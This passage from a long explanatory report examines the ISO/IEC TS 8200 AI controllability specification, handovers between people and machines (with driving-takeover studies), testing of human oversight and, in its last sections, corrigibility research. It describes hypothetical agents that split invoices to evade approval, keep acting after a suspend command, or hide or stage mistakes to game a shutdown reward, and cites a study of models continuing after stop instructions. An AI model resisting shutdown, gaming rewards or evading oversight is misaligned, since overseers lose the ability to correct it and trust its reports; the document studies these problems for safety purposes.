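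Even a complete list wouldn't show why the model acts as it does. Suppose the invoice agent learned in training that accountants approve small payments without asking questions, and now splits large invoices into small ones. Each small payment is drafted, approved and paid in the proper order, and the software reports every state correctly. The table tracks differences between states, so an objective that stays the same in all of them doesn't appear in it.

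In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) applied observability, a concept from control engineering, to language models. They proved that an observer can eventually reconstruct a model's current state from its output if the model works only with text and without randomness. "State" here means the text in the model's context window, so the observer learns what the model is processing but still has to infer its goal.

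A hidden system prompt, a set of instructions from the provider that the user can't see, makes observation harder still. Liu and colleagues tested two small models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, with 100 one-token hidden prompts. In the worst cases, about 35% of the internal paths through GPT-2 produced identical text, as did 20% of those through LLaMA-2-7B. They also built a hidden prompt that made LLaMA-2-7B begin an answer exactly as it normally would and then direct the reader to a suspicious link.

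Whether the first condition holds can therefore depend on who the controller is. If a company rents its invoice agent, the provider can read the hidden prompt but the company's accountant can't. The condition requires only that the system can represent its states to "a controller", so a provider could claim to meet it even if the accountant who approves the payments sees much less.

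## The 2024 text: how control passes between people and machines

A controller who sees that something is wrong also needs a way to act on it. Clause 6 of TS 8200 covers the means of control and how control passes from one party to another. It fills about ten of the 34 pages, under eleven headings from "Control over an AI system" to "Collaborative control". Clause 3, which is public, defines most of clause 6's terms precisely enough to apply them to an example.

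Suppose a program on a company's servers normally steers a delivery robot, and a human operator takes over when roadworks block the pavement.

### Control points and who holds them

A control point is a part of a system's interface where somebody can apply a control. It can be a function, a physical facility such as a switch, or a subsystem that receives signals. The robot's control points might be a steering command, a speed command, a radio receiver for stop signals and a red button on the lid.

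The controller is the person or machine that uses them. The definition's wording, "authorized human or another external agent", leaves unclear whether a machine needs authorisation too. If it doesn't, a thief's program that seized the steering command would count as a controller. ISO/IEC can hardly have meant that, but anyone who copies the definition into a contract should specify that machines also need authorisation.

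A span of control is a subset of the control points that serves a specific purpose. The red button and the radio receiver form the span for stopping the robot, and the steering and speed commands form the span for driving it round a hole. Two controllers can hold different spans at once, as when an operator steers the robot while a technician walks beside it with a hand near the red button. Clause 6.11, on collaborative control, probably covers such arrangements, although the definitions don't include the term.

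In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points (disengagement) and another takes them over (engagement). ISO/IEC TS 8200 states that a transfer "does not entail application of a control". If a robot is rolling towards a trench when an operator takes over, it keeps rolling until the operator steers or brakes. Investigators can use a log showing a successful transfer one second before an accident to determine who could have acted, but not whether that person had time to.

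The receiver can also be a machine, since TS 8200 describes a transfer as a handover "between agents". When the operator gives the steering back to the fleet program after the roadworks, that is a transfer in the same sense as the first. A company could pass control from one program to another all day without involving a person, so anyone who wants a human in charge has to add that requirement.

### The steps of a transfer

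Release and takeover are the two parts that every transfer needs. ISO/IEC add that an engagement can include a confirmation. A working handover usually also starts with a request, and the new controller needs to look at the system's state before doing anything. ISO/IEC warn that uncertainty can exist on both sides, the AI system's and the external agent's, and clause 6.8 is about this problem. For the robot, it might look like this:

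| Step | What the operator may not know | What the fleet program may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Request | How urgent the request is | Whether anyone has noticed it |
| Observation of state | Whether the video is live, and what is outside the camera's view | Whether the operator has understood the situation |
| Release | Whether the program has let go of every control point | Whether the operator is ready |
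| Takeover | How quickly the robot will respond to a command | Whether a command is deliberate, and whether it comes from the operator |
| Confirmation | Whether the confirmation arrived | Whether silence means a lost message or an absent operator |

The definitions don't specify whether release or takeover comes first. If the fleet program releases the steering before the operator takes it, nobody is steering for a moment. If the operator takes it first, both can send commands, and the robot needs a rule for which commands to follow. Having the operator take over first is usually safer when a machine is moving.

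If messages can get lost, the operator and the fleet program can never both be certain that a takeover has been confirmed. When the operator's confirmation is lost, the program can request it again, and the two can keep acknowledging each other's messages, but the latest message might always be the lost one. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. Designers work around it with a default, such as having the robot stop whenever it has received no message from a controller for one second. This makes the robot safer even though it remains unclear to both sides who is in charge.

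### What a control costs

ISO/IEC TS 8200 defines the cost of control as the resources it uses plus its external effects. Resources include time, space, energy and material, and external effects include side effects such as a change in the environment. For example, if an operator stops a delivery robot on a narrow pavement, the parcel arrives late, the robot uses some battery charge, and a wheelchair user may have to go round it on the road.

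The definition counts both monitoring and intervention as control. If an operator watches the robot for eight hours and never intervenes, those eight hours are still part of the cost.

Transferring control takes time and resources. The operator might need half a minute to look through the cameras, while the video uses bandwidth and the robot stands still. Clause 6.10 covers the consequences of a transfer and how to estimate its cost. (The introduction refers readers to 6.9, apparently by mistake.) According to ISO/IEC TS 8200, a transfer ideally interrupts the system and the external agent as little as possible. The introduction and the definitions give no figures.

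When designing an interface, it helps to consider separately what stopping and steering the robot demand of the operator. Pressing the stop button takes a second and requires little understanding of the situation, whereas steering requires the operator to know what is around the robot. An operator who is short of time should usually stop the robot first and then take over the steering.

### A payment interrupted halfway

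Clause 3 includes two terms familiar from databases. ISO/IEC define an atomic operation as one that is "guaranteed to be either performed or not performed", and a transaction as a set of related operations with the properties of atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability. Neither term appears in a clause heading, so the public text doesn't show how ISO/IEC use them, but both matter whenever a controller intervenes while a system is partway through a task.

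Suppose the invoice-paying agent pays a supplier €10,000 in three operations. It instructs the bank, enters the payment in the ledger, and marks the invoice as paid. The accountant presses "suspend" after the first operation, and the agent stops immediately. The money has gone but the invoice still looks unpaid, so the agent may pay again when it resumes.

A transaction would prevent this. Atomicity means either all three operations take effect or none does. Consistency means the operations leave the accounts in a state that obeys the accounting rules, for example that every payment has a matching invoice. Isolation keeps other programs from acting on a half-finished payment, and durability means a completed payment survives a power cut.

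These properties are easy to get inside a single database but harder when a bank is involved, because the company can't undo a transfer by deleting a line in its own ledger. A common remedy is to give each payment a unique reference and have the bank refuse to process the same reference twice. The agent can then safely repeat an instruction if it isn't sure whether the first one went through.

Atomicity also delays the controller. If the accountant presses "suspend" during a transaction, the agent has to finish or undo it before stopping. A designer can keep the delay short by treating each payment as its own transaction instead of bundling a whole night's payments into one.

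The same idea applies to a transfer of control. Suppose an accountant going on holiday hands the "approve" and "suspend" functions to a colleague, and the connection fails after only "approve" has been transferred. The colleague can now approve payments, but only the accountant can suspend them, and neither may realise it. An atomic transfer would hand over both functions or neither.

### From a car to its driver

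Car regulators have specified how a machine hands control to a person in much more detail than the public part of TS 8200 does. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate for long periods on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. The regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the current version allows up to 130 km/h.

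The vocabulary of TS 8200 fits this case if the car is the controlled system, with the driver and the lane-keeping software as two possible controllers. The control points are then the steering, the brakes and the accelerator.

A handover to the driver begins with a transition demand. If the software can't continue past a known point, such as the motorway exit, it must make the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver never responds. For unplanned events such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must make the demand as soon as it detects them. The demand combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration. Within four seconds it must become more insistent, with a vibration or similar physical warning unless the car is standing still.

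The car must also check that the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, and look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or conscious head movements. If it has not detected at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning, then makes a transition demand no more than 15 seconds later.

The software keeps driving during the demand, so the driver takes over before the software releases control. Besides using the off switch, the driver can take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. Holding the wheel alone is enough only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by detecting that the driver is looking at the road ahead or the mirrors. This check serves as the confirmation step, although it shows only where the driver is looking and not what the driver has understood.

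If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a standstill with its hazard lights on. The manoeuvre may begin no earlier than ten seconds after the demand starts, except after a severe failure, when it may begin at once. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing down.

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. During the manoeuvre it should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s², so stopping takes at least another nine seconds and 163 metres. If the car holds its speed until the manoeuvre begins, it travels more than 520 metres between the demand and stopping. It stops on the hard shoulder if it can, but some cars may have to stop in their own lane. A stationary car on a motorway is hardly a safe state in ISO/IEC's strict sense, but it may be the least dangerous option left.

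Control can be collaborative during a transfer, with the person and the machine sharing it. For example, a driver who brakes hard without holding the wheel overrides the car's speed control and triggers a transition demand, while the software continues to steer. After the handover, the car may reduce its steering support gradually so that the driver gets used to steering again.

The driver can't always override the system, either, although the United Nations promises in the introduction to the regulation that they can do so at any time. The detailed rules let the car delay a handover during an emergency manoeuvre until the risk of a collision has passed. They also let it weaken or suppress a driver's input that would itself cause an imminent collision. Whether such a car is briefly "out of control" under TS 8200 depends on whether an instruction that would cause a crash counts as "feasible".

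### How long drivers take

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested how quickly drivers take over from automation when there is no emergency. They put 26 drivers in a simulated car on a motorway and had them either read a newspaper or monitor the automation. According to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the drivers were aged 20 to 52, the simulated speed was 70 mph (113 km/h), and requests to take over came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds.

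The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. At 70 mph, the car travels about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer. Drivers with a newspaper were generally slower, and their times varied more. Under Regulation 157, a car at that speed could stop about 18 seconds after a transition demand, before the slowest driver had taken control.

That comparison makes the regulation look worse than it should, because nothing in the simulator forced the drivers to hurry. Some may have finished reading a sentence before putting the newspaper down. The study is better evidence of how long people take when they think they have time than of how quickly they can respond.

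Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, brought together 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 mean takeover times for different conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which drivers had a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of cause and effect:

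| Comparison | Average difference in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, against less | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone, against not holding one | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed, against alert with no other task | 1.19 s slower |
| Second takeover, against the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Request with sound, against a visual request only | 1.41 s faster |

The results for closed eyes and for sound are based on five or fewer studies each. The other results have more support, and two of them are directly relevant to Regulation 157. The car must switch off films and games on its own displays when it makes a transition demand, but it can't switch off a phone in the driver's hand. Drivers who have practised take over about a second sooner, but someone using the system on a real motorway may go weeks without a transition demand.

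Ten seconds is more than three times the average of 2.72 seconds, but that average is a poor guide to how long the slowest drivers take. It is an average of averages, and some studies left out drivers who never responded. Almost all the experiments used simulators, and only five used real cars. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe, because accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

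Giving everyone much longer isn't an obvious solution, because drivers may take a request that comes too early for a false alarm. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found recommended times ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies it compared, the recommended times left an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The paper proposes that the car predict how long the particular driver will need and add a buffer, but predicting this reliably for each driver still needs more research.

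### Hands on the wheel, mind elsewhere

ISO's *Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020), a two-part technical report, divides a handover into phases. After the request, the driver stops doing other things, looks at the road and gets their hands and feet into position. The driver then takes the first significant action, such as steering or braking, and afterwards stabilises the car. Researchers can measure how long the first phases take (the takeover time), but they also need to measure how well the driver controls the car in the last one.

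The second part lists what researchers need to control or record so that others can compare their results, including how much participants know about the system, how much they trust it, how they sit and whether they are drowsy. Experimenters can distract participants in a standard way with a memory task or a visual search task operated by hand. Participants can also mistake which mode the car is in and wrongly believe that it is monitoring the road for them. Simulators are safer than roads for these tests, but people tend to get drowsy sooner in them.

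People can take back control quickly and still perform poorly. ISO cites a 2016 experiment by Zeeb and colleagues in which reading the news or watching a video did not slow drivers in grasping the wheel but made them steer worse afterwards. They grasped the wheel almost by reflex. A car that checked only for hands on the wheel would have recorded a prompt and successful transfer.

A handover can also fail before the driver has a chance to respond. In tests of two real cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) recorded takeover requests only about half a second before the cars left their lane. Even the shortest of the 520 average takeover times collected by Zhang and colleagues is longer. Sometimes the system makes no request because it doesn't detect that it has reached its limit. ISO calls this a silent failure.

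In all these cases the interface can work correctly. The wheel turns the car, the brake slows it, and the software gives up control when the driver takes over. TS 8200's two conditions for controllability concern what the system can show and carry out, so a car could meet both even if the driver regains control too late. A manufacturer has to test people, including distracted and inexperienced ones, to find out whether they can use the control points in time.

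This will remain relevant as regulators move on to more capable cars. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Countries have six months to object (United Nations, 2026), so the rules can take effect in early 2027 at the earliest. The FIA, the international motoring federation, responded to the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, pointing out that a car's ability to drive does not guarantee that an ordinary driver will know how to operate it safely.

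### Faster software and more agents

A car can often detect a hazard several hundred metres ahead, but software may give no such warning. The accounting agent that made more than 15,000 paid requests in under an hour averaged at least four a second. If somebody had received an alert and taken over as quickly as the average driver in the 129 studies, the agent would have made another 11 requests before they did. If they had taken as long as the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, it would have made more than 100.

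A faster interface helps only a little, because the person accounts for most of the delay. Designers can instead slow down only the actions that are hard to reverse, as with the ten-minute hold on payments. They can also have another program respond first, such as an automatic spending limit. If the limit is low enough to keep the damage acceptable, a person can then take their time deciding whether to restart the agent.

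One person overseeing many agents can deal with only a limited number of handovers. Suppose an operator looks after a fleet of delivery robots, requests for help arrive at random, and each takes exactly three minutes to handle. The operator can then handle at most 20 requests an hour. If an average of λ requests arrive each hour, the operator is busy for a share ρ = λ/20 of the time, and a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before the operator starts on a request as 3ρ/(2(1 − ρ)) minutes.

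| Requests an hour | Share of the operator's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 4.5 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 28.5 minutes |
| 20 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 15 to 19 requests an hour makes the average wait more than six times as long. A company that tests handovers with one robot and one operator would never notice this, however many times it ran the test. It has to test with the number of robots the operator will supervise.

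The real situation can be worse than the table, because requests don't always arrive independently. If heavy snow covers the pavements, dozens of robots may request help within a minute. The operator could stop the whole fleet with a single command, much like the stop button that Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions for a single system. But that would also stop robots that didn't need help, and might leave some in the middle of a crossing. Each robot therefore needs its own equivalent of the minimum risk manoeuvre to carry out while it waits, such as pulling over to the edge of the pavement.

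## Requirements, levels and tests, and later research on testing oversight

Clauses 7 to 9 of TS 8200 cover what a controllable system must be able to do, how to design one and how to test it. They run from page 19 to page 29 and are followed by two annexes of examples. The table of contents lists the clauses' headings and starting pages.

| Part | First page | Subjects in the headings |
|---|---|---|
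| Clause 7, controllability | 19 | Considerations; general requirements; requirements for systems that keep learning; controllability levels |
| Clause 8, design and implementation | 22 | Principles; inception stage; design stage, including architecture, training data, risk management and safety-critical systems; suggestions for the development stage |
| Clause 9, verification and validation | 26 | Process and output of each; functional and non-functional testing; retrospective validation |
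| Annexes A and B | 30 | Example documents for verification and for validation |

Judging by the page numbers, all the requirements in clause 7.2 take up less than two pages (20 and 21). The headings on architecture, training data, risk management, safety-critical systems and the development stage all fall on page 25, so the advice on training data is probably no longer than a paragraph or two. That is too short to explain how a developer could find and correct an objective that a system learned in training, although ISO/IEC could still recommend doing so.

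How much a requirement demands also depends on how much it leaves open. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* (Ho-Dac and Martinez, 2024) grades rules on human oversight by how binding their verb is and by whether they apply directly or leave the details to whoever has to follow them. For example, "The robot shall stop on command" lets the manufacturer decide how fast, unless the rule adds a limit such as "within half a second". The heading of clause 7.2.1, "General requirements", doesn't show which kind of requirement the clause contains.

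Russia adopted the committee draft of the specification as a preliminary national standard on 1 January 2024, and that standard expires on 1 January 2027, according to Gostinfo's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence. Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2023). Because the standard is based on a draft, a Russian company that follows it may be working to different requirements from those in the published specification.

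### Systems that keep learning

Clause 7.2.2 has separate requirements for continuous learning systems, which keep training while in use. The heading doesn't show what the requirements are, but such systems need them because they can change after they are tested. Suppose the invoice agent learns every night from the accountants' decisions. The model paying suppliers in March would differ from the one tested in January. The stop command may still work, because it is part of the surrounding software, but the agent may have learned to do things that its log wasn't designed to record.

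*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) recommends that providers update their safety evidence whenever they retrain or retune a model, and that a rule written in advance require a new evaluation after significant changes. When an agent learns every night, it is hard to decide which changes are significant. A company could repeat a short set of tests each morning and run the full set only if a result changes.

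### Levels without a public scale

The heading of clause 7.3, on controllability levels, doesn't show whether a higher level is better. Guessing would be risky, because on the C0 to C3 scale that car engineers use, the highest class is the worst. A customer who sees "controllability level 2" in a brochure for an AI product would need to read clause 7.3 to know whether that is good.

### Two tests of a stop button

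Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it serves the need it is meant for, so a system can pass one and fail the other.

Suppose the specification for a delivery robot requires it to stop within half a second of receiving a stop command, at any speed up to 1.5 metres per second. A tester sends 500 stop commands at different speeds, on wet and dry ground, and times each stop. The robot passes because it always stops in time, and so it never travels more than 0.75 metres after a command.

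To validate the stop function, the company seats ordinary operators at their usual screens. At some point in a four-hour shift, a child-sized dummy rolls out three metres in front of a robot moving at full speed. The robot would reach the dummy in two seconds and may need half a second to stop, so the operator has 1.5 seconds to notice the dummy and press the button. An operator who is looking at another robot will probably be too late, even though the button works. The company might conclude that the robot should move more slowly or brake by itself.

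ISO/IEC list functional and non-functional testing under verification. In software engineering, functional tests check what a system does, and non-functional tests check how well it does it. A functional test might check that the stop command works in every state the robot can be in, including reversing and waiting for help. A non-functional test might check that the command still takes effect within half a second when 200 robots share a network.

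ISO/IEC TS 8200 includes retrospective validation under validation. In manufacturing, the term usually means judging a process already in use from its accumulated records. If ISO/IEC use it in that sense, the robot company would review a year of logged stop commands. This could reveal situations nobody thought to stage in a test, but the log wouldn't include commands that an operator should have given but didn't. To find those cases, the company would have to look through video, complaints and accident reports.

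The annexes with example documents are informative, so companies can use their own forms, but anyone filling them in must apply ISO/IEC's strict definition of success: "simultaneous achievement by all characteristics of required performance". If the specification requires a robot to stop and to report that it has stopped, a robot that stops without reporting it has not succeeded.

### States that nobody listed

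The reseller iTeh publishes a sample of TS 8200 that is longer than the free preview. It continues to the start of clause 6 and includes several passages about testing.

In clause 5.3, ISO/IEC recommend that designers identify target states (states the stakeholders find acceptable) and that testers verify and validate the transitions to them. They also acknowledge that nobody can determine all the possible outputs of a deep learning model in advance, so "unidentified states can always exist". Testers can show that an agent goes to "suspended" from every state in its table, but not from states missing from the table, such as the accounting agent's runaway loop.

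ISO/IEC also say that when a transition fails, the system can return to its original state and either stay there or try again. That is sensible for most commands but dangerous for a stop command, because a robot that fails to stop would go back to moving. A tester should therefore disable the brake and check which state the robot ends up in.

Clause 6.1 contains the closest thing to a public pass mark. Control is effective, according to ISO/IEC, if at least these conditions hold:

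- It serves a specific purpose with acceptable side effects.
- The controller uses the correct span of control.
- The control works as intended.

A controller could meet all of these and still press the button for a bad reason, or fail to press it when it matters. Because a controller can be a machine, a tester could replace the operator with a script that sends stop commands, and the robot could still pass.

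### Checklists and experiments

ISO/IEC call controllability "a technical prerequisite of human oversight", a phrase that doesn't specify what else oversight needs. Ho-Dac and Martinez propose that oversight consists of understanding the system, monitoring it and intervening in it. A controllable system gives a person something to monitor and a way to intervene, but it can't give them an understanding of the system.

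Researchers have only recently begun to work out how to test human oversight. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found little research on how to score it. The criteria it collected include whether the person overseeing the system has had adequate training and whether the system has defined limits at which it must stop completely.

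Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a range of possible tests, with a checklist at one end. An auditor confirms, for example, that the system has a stop button and that the overseer has had adequate training and been told that people tend to trust AI too much. This is quick, but a company can satisfy every item and still employ an overseer who misses most mistakes. It is also hard to know when the list is complete, because auditors could keep adding items, such as the overseer's skills or the length of a shift.

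Experiments are at the other end. Real overseers monitor the system for a set time, while researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the system correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, such as two ways of explaining the system's outputs. Experiments measure how well overseers perform, which people using the checklist can only assume. But experiments are expensive and need people trained in psychology or a related field. A result from a hospital may not apply to a bank, or even to the same hospital after a software update or a change of staff.

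Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, and a company that ticked every box would never reach the experiment. It might be better to base the decision on how much harm a missed error could do, so that a hospital would have to run the experiment however good its checklist looked.

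Some problems affect the whole range. An experimenter who scores an overseer on fairness must choose among definitions that can't all be satisfied at once. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications that a company thought of afterwards. Their position paper makes arguments but reports no experiment of its own.

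### Scoring an overseer

In 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to discuss human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents the resulting framework, in which oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

Overseers can achieve this in three increasingly demanding ways. In a handover, they take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, they identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, people and the AI perform better together than either would alone. An accountant might handle payments correctly during an outage but miss forged invoices on an ordinary day, so testing handovers can't replace testing error detection.

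The framework treats monitoring as signal detection, in which a person has to pick out signs of trouble from harmless information. Researchers should therefore report the share of errors caught and the share of good outputs rejected separately, because overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 invoices are wrong. An accountant who approves everything is right 98% of the time but catches no errors. Another who catches 15 of the 20 errors but also rejects 49 good invoices is right only 94.6% of the time, but is much more useful.

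Errors this rare also make the experiment slow. Researchers can plant extra errors, but accountants who know they are in a test may check more carefully than usual.

Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for documenting who oversees what, and they tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. These trials show that the template helps people find gaps in a plan, but they didn't measure whether it reduces harm.

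### Why overseers accept wrong answers

*The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, defines automation bias as the tendency to accept an AI's suggestion without enough scrutiny, even when it contradicts other evidence or the person's own judgement. The guide recommends explaining the AI's outputs on dashboards and having set procedures for overriding them.

Explanations may not help overseers when the AI is wrong, which is mainly when overseers are needed. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Cecil and colleagues in which people selected job candidates with the help of an AI. Explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect advice. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which doctors reviewed X-rays outside their own speciality. Those doctors benefited from advice with explanations, but the benefit came from correct advice. A persuasive explanation could make the AI's mistakes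 harder to catch.

More reliable AI doesn't remove the problem either. An accountant who has approved 2,000 correct payments in a row has had no practice at spotting a bad one and has little reason to keep looking. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to monitoring passively for long periods, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting outputs quickly. Relying on AI can also erode the expertise that people need to oversee it.

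### What a pass says about the accountant

The Dagstuhl framework lists five preconditions for successful monitoring and intervention. Applying them to the invoice agent shows how much a controllability test can establish.

| Precondition | Example | Can a controllability test check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The information is available | The approval screen shows the supplier's bank account number | Yes |
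| The overseer notices it | The accountant sees that the number has changed | No |
| The overseer interprets it correctly | The accountant realises that the change may mean fraud | No |
| The overseer is able to act | The accountant has the permission, skill and willingness to reject the payment | Only the permission |
| The intervention is feasible | "Suspend" takes effect before the money leaves | Yes, but not whether the accountant has time to use it |

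Passing the test is good evidence that the agent displays the right information and obeys commands under the conditions the tester tried. But if the accountant approves everything, the company may be no safer than without one. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, a 2026 article on clinical AI, makes a similar point about hospitals, where a nominal human check can satisfy the procedure but leave the AI's influence largely unchanged.

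Passing the test could even make the accountant's position worse. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can shift the blame for failures onto individual overseers who were responsible but had no real power to prevent harm. After a fraud, the company could cite its test report as proof that the "suspend" button worked. The report would be more useful if it also recorded who or what pressed the button, because a test run by a script or by the engineer who built the button doesn't show how an accountant would perform at the end of a long shift.

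## Learning agents since 2024: does the specification reach a system's goals?

The invoice agent that learned to split large invoices can pass every test of its stop command and still need a different objective. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists three reasons why developers may need to change a system's goal after release. They may have specified the goal badly, for example by training a chatbot to give answers that users approve of, which teaches it to flatter them. The system may have learned a different goal from the one they specified, which shows only in unfamiliar situations. Or the developers may change their minds about what they want.

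### Reasons to read it as operational only

Controllability in TS 8200 concerns intervention in a system's functioning, and "functioning" most naturally means what the system does while it runs. The definition of control fits that reading because it takes the expected output as given. If the company expects an approval for every payment, the agent that splits invoices meets that expectation. The definition doesn't require the controller to ask whether the expectation is complete or why the agent meets it.

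An agent might receive a "suspend" command and keep making payments because it learned in training that completed payments score well. It can obey the command, so it doesn't seem to be in the out of control state, which covers only systems that cannot obey. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models sometimes carried on after an instruction to stop, even when they had confirmed that it was genuine. One could argue that an agent "cannot" obey if its training makes it ignore the command every time, but that argument is hard to apply to an agent that usually obeys.

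The title of TS 8200 is weaker evidence. It refers to "automated" systems, and ISO/IEC reserve "autonomous" for systems that can change their own goal or domain of use without outside control. Firlej and Taeihagh point out in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) that many writers use "autonomous" more loosely, for machines with some ability to learn. Under ISO/IEC's narrower usage, an agent that learned a bad goal in training is still an automated system, so the title doesn't exclude it.

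### Wording that leaves room for goals

Two definitions in TS 8200 together allow a broader reading. A control point can be a function, and ISO/IEC define a function as a "defined objective or characteristic action" of a system. A control point can therefore be an objective, if somebody has defined it and it is part of the interface. The invoice agent's written instructions fit this description. A manager who changes "pay invoices as early as possible" to "pay invoices on the due date" uses a control point to change what the agent pursues.

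A command that starts retraining could also count as a control point, because it triggers an action of the system. This matters for an objective the agent learned in training, because it isn't written in the instructions, where someone could edit it. ISO/IEC borrowed the definition of "function", so they may never have intended the definitions to combine this way, but the wording permits it.

The definition of a state is also open to interpretation. Internal parameters help to represent a system's state, and retraining changes a neural network's parameters, so it would move the system to a new state, just as a stop command does. ISO/IEC may have had simpler parameters in mind, such as a speed setting. Even someone with a copy of all the parameters usually can't tell from them what the agent is trying to achieve. A copy of several billion parameters would satisfy the first condition for controllability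 only if the controller could make use of them.

In clause 5.1, ISO/IEC TS 8200 also describes a person who decides on "control logics" while the system is operating and gives it feedback "for further action". That feedback could include training, since developers train many models on human feedback, but "further action" might only mean the system's next step, such as a payment. The clauses on training data and on systems that keep learning might come closer to covering a system's goals, though both are short.

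### Permitted but not required

Imagine three invoice agents on the market, all with a readable log and a working stop command.

| Product | What the customer can change | Meets the two conditions in clause 5.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Whether the agent runs | Yes |
| Editable | Also its written instructions | Yes |
| Retrainable | Also what it has learned, with tests to check the result | Yes |

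If a contract required only those two conditions, the customer couldn't reject the basic product for lacking retraining. The maker of the retrainable product could still fairly advertise retraining as part of the product's controllability. So TS 8200 permits goal-level control, but its public part doesn't require it.

A requirement could be read into the second condition, under which the system can accept and execute "the control instructions from a controller". If that means every instruction, and "never split an invoice again" is one, the basic product fails. But so would almost every other product, because no system can carry out everything a controller might think of. More plausibly, designers decide which instructions count when they choose the control points. Clause 7.2, which contains the requirements, could still name some instructions that every system must accept.

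### Corrigibility

Even the retrainable product might not be enough if the agent worked against the retraining. Such an agent would not be corrigible. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, and they list four minimum requirements for such a system.

| A corrigible system | Closest match in the public part of TS 8200 |
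|---|---|
| Tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or switch it off | It can accept and execute instructions |
| Does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers | It can represent its states well enough for control |
| Tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them | None |
| Keeps itself correctable as it changes itself or creates other systems | Only the heading on systems that keep learning |

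The matches in the first two rows concern what a system is able to do, whereas corrigibility concerns what it is disposed to do.

An agent can resist correction without having a survival instinct. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that assigns a number, its utility, to every possible outcome and picks the action with the highest expected utility. If its utility is the number of invoices it pays, it expects to pay fewer once somebody switches it off or retrains it to reject forgeries, so it has a reason to avoid both. The same is true of an agent with almost any other goal.

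Developers could reward the agent for shutting down when somebody presses a button, but the right reward is hard to set. Suppose the agent expects 100 points from a normal day's work. If shutting down earns 50, the agent gains by giving up a few points to hide a mistake that would make the accountant press the button. If shutting down earns 200, the agent gains by making a mistake on purpose. A reward of 100 removes both incentives, but the right figure changes whenever the day goes better or worse than expected.

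Soares and colleagues therefore examined "utility indifference", a technique that keeps adjusting the reward so that the agent expects the same reward whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. One of the two new problems this creates is that the agent has no reason to make any effort to ensure that software it writes also shuts down when the button is pressed, because the adjustment makes up for any loss.

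The agent can also gain by pressing its own button after bad news. In their example, the agent earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 points if it only watches. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. An unpressed button is then worth 10 points, and the reward for a press rises to match. The agent now expects 10 points however the coin lands.

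None of the proposals that Soares and colleagues examined met all of their criteria, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes stable indifference to correction as an unsolved problem. It also cites the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who is more hopeful. He argues that corrigibility is a "broad basin", meaning that a roughly corrigible agent would help people find and fix its remaining faults, and so become more corrigible over time. No result yet shows which view is right. Nayebi (2026) sees corrigibility as a more neutral target than full alignment, because nobody has to specify all human values first.

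### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a way to give a machine a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't certain what that is. It can act without waiting for the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to press the switch.

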